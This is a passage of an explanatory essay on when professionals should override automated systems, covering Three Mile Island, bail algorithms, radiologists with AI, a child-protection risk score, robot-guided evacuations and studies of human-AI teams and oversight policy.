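The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had minutes to think, and they deliberately overrode a safety system that was working correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water began to escape.

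A reactor still produces a great deal of heat after it shuts down, so its core must stay covered with water. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced in around 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because an instrument reading made them think the system held too much water. The instrument measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally contains some steam to cushion changes in pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. A high level in the tank usually meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But the valve was at the top of the tank, so the leak drew water up into the tank while the reactor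 was losing water. No instrument directly measured the water level around the core.

A light in the control room also misled them, because it went out when the valve received an electrical signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators had evidence of a leak, since the pressure kept falling while the emergency pumps were running. But the level in the tank fitted what they already believed. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted.

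The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. It also blamed their training and the design of the control room. The operators overrode the automatic system because they relied on one instrument and a rule from their training, and thought they could judge the reactor's condition better than the system that had started the pumps. They did not act out of a general distrust of machines. Like the pilots who relied on seeing the other aircraft, they acted on misleading information that seemed to justify an override.

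Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and when the operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, they cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged because the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the pumps running, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island before the accident.

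## Do professionals' overrides make outcomes better or worse?

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode a machine that was right, but some people who override a machine have information it lacks. Accident reports can't show which is more common, because investigators rarely study an override that prevented an accident or made no difference. Courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies provide less biased evidence, because their staff routinely disagree with machines and record their decisions. In the best study of bail, most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. Staff at one child-protection hotline were good at spotting some of a machine's errors.

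### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge deciding on bail chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm may advise her by predicting how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again. If she releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, we can later check whether he did either. But if she detains someone it recommended releasing, nobody can know what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

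Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 88 and detains 12. The court's records look the same whether she has jailed 12 harmless people or stopped 12 people from offending or missing court.

A simple comparison of judges with an algorithm is useless because too much is unknown about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city on the east coast of the United States. They calculated that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

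Researchers get around the problem by comparing judges. Many courts assign cases more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one receive similar defendants. Suppose each receives 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 get into trouble, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 do. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick out the ten highest-risk defendants among the lenient judge's 90. If five of those ten got into trouble, detaining all ten would have left 80 people free and nine in trouble, three fewer than under the strict judge. Researchers know all these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 90.

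Judges may also override an algorithm when they agree with it about the risk. A judge who thinks jail should be a last resort will release some people the algorithm recommended detaining, even if she ranks defendants exactly as it does. More of the people she releases will probably get into trouble, but because of her values rather than a lack of skill. A fair test therefore compares her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that worse results would mean she had released the wrong people.

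### How judges compare with the algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how well an algorithm could make bail decisions. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

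Those figures describe a policy in which the algorithm's ranking replaces the judge's. They suggest that judges working alone often misjudge risk, which is consistent with the older comparisons of experts and formulas. But a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation and can override it might do better than either the judge or the algorithm alone.

Angelova and colleagues tested this in a court whose judges had received such recommendations for years. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave defendants points for factors such as age and previous convictions, and recommended detention for those with the highest risk of a new arrest. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which set a clear standard for a good decision.

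| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | Judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| **All cases** | 100% | 18% |

To find out how the algorithm would have done alone, the researchers needed the misconduct rate among all defendants below a given risk score, including those whom judges had detained. For each judge, they calculated the share of these defendants who were released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line through the judges' figures and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing. Many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores so that they could compare every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

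An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Letting the algorithm decide at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year.

These are shares of judges, not of overrides. A judge among the 90 per cent may have made many good overrides and even more bad ones, and the study can't show how many of each. It also can't show whether a particular defendant should have gone free, because the method estimates outcomes only for groups.

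Angelova and colleagues also report that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This finding is less certain. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent got into trouble, and the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have got into trouble, so the people judges jailed were safer on average than the people they released. But the 14.7 per cent has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. At the upper end, the judges would have done slightly better than chance. The margin of error for the 69 per cent runs from about 41 to 97.

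The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. The plausible range for the share of judges who did worse is about 78 per cent to almost all. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, which judges might have been trying harder to prevent than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The court's algorithm was fairly simple, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than a more sophisticated model that used the same facts.

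### What the better judges did differently

The researchers put judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the algorithm in a weaker group and the rest in a better group. At the same release rates, misconduct was 3.5 percentage points higher for the weaker group than under the algorithm, and 1.5 points lower for the better group. The results for individual judges were too imprecise to assign each one to a group with confidence, but the differences were not just luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance variation.

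The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores, so a court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict judges' results either. Only a background in the police did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

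The two groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in similar ways. Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated each group's decisions from those facts alone, much as Dawes had modelled clinicians, and the two models would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which Dawes's clinicians seldom did, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The researchers conclude that the better judges had found useful private information and that the weaker ones were mostly adding noise.

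Both groups of judges had access to much the same private information, most of it in a written report about the defendant. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, although these factors did predict misconduct.

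The weaker judges also reacted to cases that should not have affected their decisions. After they saw a defendant accused of committing murder or another very violent crime while on bail, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the crime had almost no bearing on the next person in court. The better judges' rates hardly changed after such cases.

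Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from predicting risk. They were more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or supervision until trial, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision keep people out of trouble, a judge who orders them will get better results even if she releases the same people. The study can't separate this effect from better prediction, so it may overstate how well the best judges predict.

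Judges' decisions to follow or override advice can also depend on the consequences for themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges are very unlikely to have had less private information for only those few weeks. They probably feared the publicity if someone they had released against advice committed a crime.

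A recommendation can also make leniency safer for a judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because a judge who followed advice can point to it if the decision goes wrong.

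### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

Medical researchers can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by giving the same X-ray to many doctors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information that the estimates didn't reflect.

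Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. They treated a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists, who could be wrong.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85 per cent of the time. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own assessments raised this to 88 per cent, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked. Some of this came from the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

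Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their estimates moved closer to the AI's, narrowing the average gap by 18 per cent. Losses in some cases cancelled out gains in others. Radiologists improved when they had been unsure, or when the AI gave a condition a very low probability. They got worse when they had been confident that a condition was absent, or when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

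Someone who weighed evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the radiologists' results with a model of how people update their beliefs. In a simplified form,

new odds = odds from own reading × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The weight a radiologist gives this evidence is *b*, where 1 is full weight. The radiologists behaved as if *b* was less than 1, so they gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect.

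The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as completely new evidence. The prediction was based on the same X-ray they had looked at, so they had already taken part of that information into account.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, reads the history, and puts the chance of a condition at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI's prediction is four times as common among patients who have the condition as among those who don't, mostly because of the same shadow. A radiologist who has already considered the shadow should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.2 after seeing the prediction. The table shows the result, with *b* set to 0.5 for the case where the radiologist gives the AI too little weight.

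| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25% |
| Weighs it correctly | 29% |
| Gives it too little weight but allows for the shadow | 27% |
| Gives it too little weight and counts the shadow twice | 40% |

If the radiologist's only mistake is giving the AI too little weight, she still ends up closer to the correct answer than if she had ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues show that this holds in general, so automation neglect alone reduces the benefit of good advice but can't make the advice harmful. Counting the same evidence twice can make it harmful, because the radiologist may then move much too far towards the AI's answer even while giving it less weight than she should, as she does in the example.

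The experiment recorded probabilities and treatment recommendations rather than overrides, so it can't show what share of overrides helped. But it suggests that persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would solve only part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists can't learn to combine their own reading with the AI's properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's prediction or to the AI alone.

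The radiologists knew that a mistake could not harm anyone, because the patients had already been treated. But they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably does not explain the result. The AI is a bigger limitation, because it was published in 2019 and reads only chest X-rays.

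### The gap between doctors and current AI

Current systems can diagnose a much wider range of conditions. In a study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model given emergency patients' medical profiles and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the results for 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and for a set of emergency cases.

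| Test | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnoses, OpenAI model | 55% | 67% |
| Difficult journal cases, MAI-DxO | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them | 83% |
| Emergency cases, MAI-DxO | 47% | 80% |

With a gap this wide, a doctor who disagrees with the AI is much more likely than the AI to be wrong. If their errors are independent, as in the earlier example of 100 cases, only the AI will be right nearly nine times as often as only the doctor in the difficult journal cases, even when the doctor has reference materials. In Microsoft's emergency cases, the ratio would be about 4.5 to 1.

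Those ratios probably overstate the gap in a hospital. The doctors in Microsoft's study were general practitioners and general internists, but specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients. A simulation also removes much of a doctor's private information, such as seeing on a ward that a patient looks far sicker than the test results suggest.

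These figures also compare doctors and AI working separately. They show how damaging a careless override could be, but not how often doctors who see the AI's diagnosis would overrule it, or whether those overrides would help. Agarwal's experiment is a reason not to assume that a doctor and an AI together will do better than the AI alone.

### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence for overrides comes from a computer fault at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A model calculated the score from public records, such as earlier contact with child-protection services and criminal history. If the model predicted an especially high risk that a child would be removed from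 home, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some scores, often because database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data include 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool, and exclude calls that the law required staff to investigate.

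Staff paid some attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45 per cent of calls, because the agency had limited resources, but they chose different ones. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool arrived to 71 per cent afterwards.

Staff also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls that staff had sent for investigation, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

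Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels by not investigating the call, and 43 per cent of the labels that were errors. In most of the lower score ranges, they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report what share of the overrides helped, but these figures give some idea for the mandatory labels. Staff overrode wrong labels only about 1.3 times as often as labels in general (43/34), so most of the labels they overrode were correct unless about 40 per cent or more of all labels were wrong. Some of those overrides may still have been sensible, because staff also consider things the score leaves out, such as a recent investigation of the family. But outcomes are missing here too, because no social worker visited the families whose calls staff screened out.

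The staff's success with low scores does not necessarily show that people can tell when a machine is wrong. When a call deserved a mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. They may have recognised the error and corrected it, or they may have decided these calls from the conversation and the records without paying much attention to the score. The figures would look the same in both cases, and the children were better protected either way.

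In this study, a "wrong" score is one the computer miscalculated. Staff could see the correct records in another system, so they had the information the faulty score lacked. Recognising that a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular child is much harder, because it requires predicting the child's future better than the model does. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well.

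### Which overrides add information

The hotline staff and the better judges both seem to have used evidence that the machine had not used or had got wrong. But having such evidence is not enough, since the weaker judges read the same kind of reports. The evidence must predict the outcome strongly enough to outweigh everything the machine has taken into account, as the professor's broken leg does. A wrong entry in a database can easily do that, but an out-of-state address usually can't.

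Overrides tend to add error when they come from a vivid recent case, fear of blame, or evidence already included in the machine's prediction. Angelova and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who more often overruled a recommendation ended up with worse employees. A 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues found that differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A study by Finkelstein and colleagues may point the other way. It found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

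The bail and child-protection results also differ because the researchers studied different kinds of cases. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm across all their cases, and in most of these the algorithm was presumably working as designed. De-Arteaga and colleagues focused on cases where the score was known to be faulty, so overriding it was more likely to help. Someone can be good at catching a machine's worst errors and still make decisions less accurate overall by rejecting too many of its correct recommendations.

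Professionals do not reliably learn from experience which of their overrides are good, because they see only some of the results. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant against the machine's advice may learn of her mistake from the newspaper. If she jails a harmless defendant against its advice, he has no chance to show that he would have been safe to release, and she may count the case as a success.

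## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have done alone, but a judge who always follows it can't correct its mistakes. Some researchers think it is more dangerous to follow a wrong machine than to overrule a correct one. In two experiments that simulated danger, people followed a robot that had just lost its way and an AI that gave random advice. Other evidence suggests that the same people often make both mistakes, and that the machine's accuracy strongly affects which one is more common.

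### Why people stop checking

Automation bias usually begins when people check less. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept a machine's answer without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can give. They rarely mean to hand over responsibility. A nurse with several patients may glance at a silent monitor and move on because other patients need her more.

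A machine's record of success gives people another reason to check it less. Suppose that a full check takes three minutes and reveals half of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, a reviewer finds one error for every hour of checking. If it is wrong in 1 of 100, finding one takes ten hours. Checking a better machine less is partly sensible, but the reviewer will then probably miss the rare error.

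Small amounts of extra work can also discourage people from correcting a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The researchers also cite a 2021 study in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

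Working with a machine for a long time can make people worse at checking it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research showing that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their work. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also describes a mismatch in which an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

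### Following a robot in a mock fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow an unreliable robot in an emergency (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

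All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it go wrong. That half was only 13 people, so the true rate of following after seeing an error could be as low as about 75 per cent, which is still high.

Following the robot may have been reasonable, though, because smoke filled the hallway participants had come through and the robot was pointing to an exit. Some smaller follow-up tests are better evidence of over-reliance. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers in all, so these tests can only have involved about 16 people.

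The researchers suggest that people under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations. Participants may have known they were not in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. No one refused to follow the robot unless it made a mistake during the emergency itself.

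Earlier mistakes mattered more in an online simulation by Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. They divided 480 people into eight groups, and everyone followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. For half the groups, the robot took an obviously roundabout route. Participants then had 40 seconds to find an exit in an emergency. Either the robot led the way or a series of robots pointed the way, and in some groups a crowd ran in the opposite direction.

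| Share who followed the robot's directions | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot leads, no crowd** | 75% | 60% |
| **Robot leads, crowd runs the other way** | 45% | 12% |
| **Robots point, no crowd** | 27% | 19% |
| **Robots point, crowd runs the other way** | 2% | 3% |

When people could follow a crowd instead of a robot, far fewer followed the robot if it had made a mistake earlier. Without a crowd, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. People may keep following a machine they doubt when they have no better guide, which would help explain how people behaved in the mock fire.

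Most people also followed robots in more recent physical tests. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during experiments with 112 people, and 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found that people chose similar exits and trusted the robot to a similar degree.

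But that comparison used a simulation and a staged emergency, not a real fire. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains that people who know they are in an experiment are hard to convince that an emergency is real, and that a very convincing fake could make them panic. His laboratory had mixed results when it used physical experiments to check its earlier simulations.

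### An AI that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine directing drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

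| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 | 423 |
| **First answer was right** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed their answer when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Final answer was right when the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The 41.3 per cent figure seems too low. People who changed 67.3 per cent of their answers at random would have been right about 45 per cent of the time, and Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. Even if the figure is wrong, the robot's advice made participants much less accurate.

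Participants had some reason to change their minds. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether they had been right. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They would have been right to switch if it had been better, but they were wrong to assume it was competent without any evidence.

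Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task in their experiments was nothing like real military targeting and was not particularly stressful. They recommend testing people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. A real operator would also usually have more information to rely on than the memory of a symbol.

### Are people and AI better together?

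The robot and drone experiments used faulty machines, so they can't show whether oversight helps on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d* but corrects for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

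Combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate at two tasks but people were more accurate at one than the other.

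| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their errors independently, someone who picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. The bird watchers came close to that score, but the people judging reviews would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers.

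The problem seems to persist with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work, so some errors may remain, but the agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring. Both analyses average across different measures, such as speed, accuracy and quality, and do not give extra weight to disasters.

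The experiments may also underestimate what overseers could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants which answers were right. Only ten papers included that feedback. When the human and AI together were compared with the better of the two alone, the average effect size was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 against −0.31).

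No study in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Feedback is also hard to provide for some of the most serious decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

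In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but senior officials had chosen to give them the system.

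Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that changes none. He thinks officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

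There is still a case for keeping a person in charge, even if most of this evidence is right. Reviewers who miss most errors can still be useful if they catch the most harmful ones. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County did notice many scores that were too low. Green mentions that study but contrasts it with evidence that an algorithm's errors can make experts' judgements worse. Berger's results suggest that people may also do better under better conditions. Green accepts that asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer can help.

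This defence is more convincing against Green's first objection than his second. It shows that poor oversight is not inevitable, but an agency can still use a reviewer as an excuse to adopt a bad algorithm. Even perfect reviewers could not justify an algorithm that violates people's rights when it works as intended. The defence also depends on evidence that a particular agency's reviewers catch serious errors. Green wants agencies to publish such evidence and win public approval before using an algorithm.

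### Making both mistakes

Green says that people both discount accurate advice and rely on inaccurate advice. This can happen because people often decide by how sure they feel, which is an unreliable guide to whether they are right. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched.

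The results imply that participants in that experiment often accepted the robot's bad advice and often rejected its good advice. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, then when it disagreed they abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers and kept about 28 per cent of their wrong ones.

We can't tell whether people catch a machine's errors by counting how often they agree with it. Suppose three reviewers each handle 100 cases with two possible answers, and the machine is right in 90.

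| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Agreed with the machine | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal reviewer** | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Average reviewer** | 5 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90 | 90 |
| **Poor reviewer** | 10 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 | 80 |

All three reviewers agree with the machine equally often, but one corrects all its errors, one makes no difference overall, and one corrects nothing and adds ten errors. Some official guidance nevertheless treats too much agreement as a sign that nobody is really overseeing the machine, a test that a reviewer could pass by rejecting advice at random.

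### Which mistake is more common

The machine's accuracy determines how many chances people have to make each mistake:

- errors from under-reliance = share of advice that is right × share of right advice rejected
- errors from over-reliance = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice accepted

Suppose a reviewer rejects 10 per cent of a machine's right advice (under-reliance) and accepts 60 per cent of its wrong advice (over-reliance). If the machine is right 70 per cent of the time, 100 cases will produce 7 errors from under-reliance and 18 from over-reliance. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the figures are 9.5 and 3. Under-reliance becomes the more common error once the machine is right more than about 86 per cent of the time, although one wrongly accepted recommendation may do more harm than several wrongly rejected ones.

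People rely more on machines that are more accurate, but the increase may be too small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool fail to draw a diagram correctly in one, three or five of ten attempts. They then bid for a chance to win 50 cents by using the tool. If it kept failing at the same rate, that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so participants undervalued the best tool most. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But overseers who adjust this weakly to a machine's accuracy would rely too little on very good machines and too much on very bad ones.

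People also have to notice an error before they can reject it. The robot lost followers only when it made obvious mistakes during the fire. Language models' errors can be harder to notice because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the models state false information as fluently and confidently as true information. But what people see can also mislead them, as when pilots ignore a collision warning because they think they have the other aircraft in sight.

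A heavy workload tends to push people towards whichever response takes less effort. If the machine has already filled in an answer, accepting it is usually easier, as in Beck's experiment. But if they have to act on the machine's output, ignoring it may be easier. Wagner notes that many people assume a fire alarm is false and do nothing.

There is less evidence on expertise. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 update found that people recruited from online work platforms benefited less from AI than others. Attitudes may also matter, since people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors in Beck's experiment. That advantage would presumably shrink if the machine were rarely wrong, because sceptics would have fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject.

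People's skill relative to the machine seems to matter more than whether they are experts. Doctors who are less accurate than a diagnostic AI may be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, unless they have information about the patient that the AI wasn't given.

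## Designing who decides and when a person may override

An organisation can decide whether a person or a machine acts first, and how much the other may change, even if it cannot make its staff more accurate than the machine. A pilot who responds too slowly to a collision warning may be willing to let an autopilot respond instead. A forecaster who refuses to use a model may accept it if she can adjust its forecasts by a few points.

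### Letting people adjust the result

In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Each participant received one of four offers:

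- use all the model's forecasts unchanged, or none of them
- use the model but change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or use none of them
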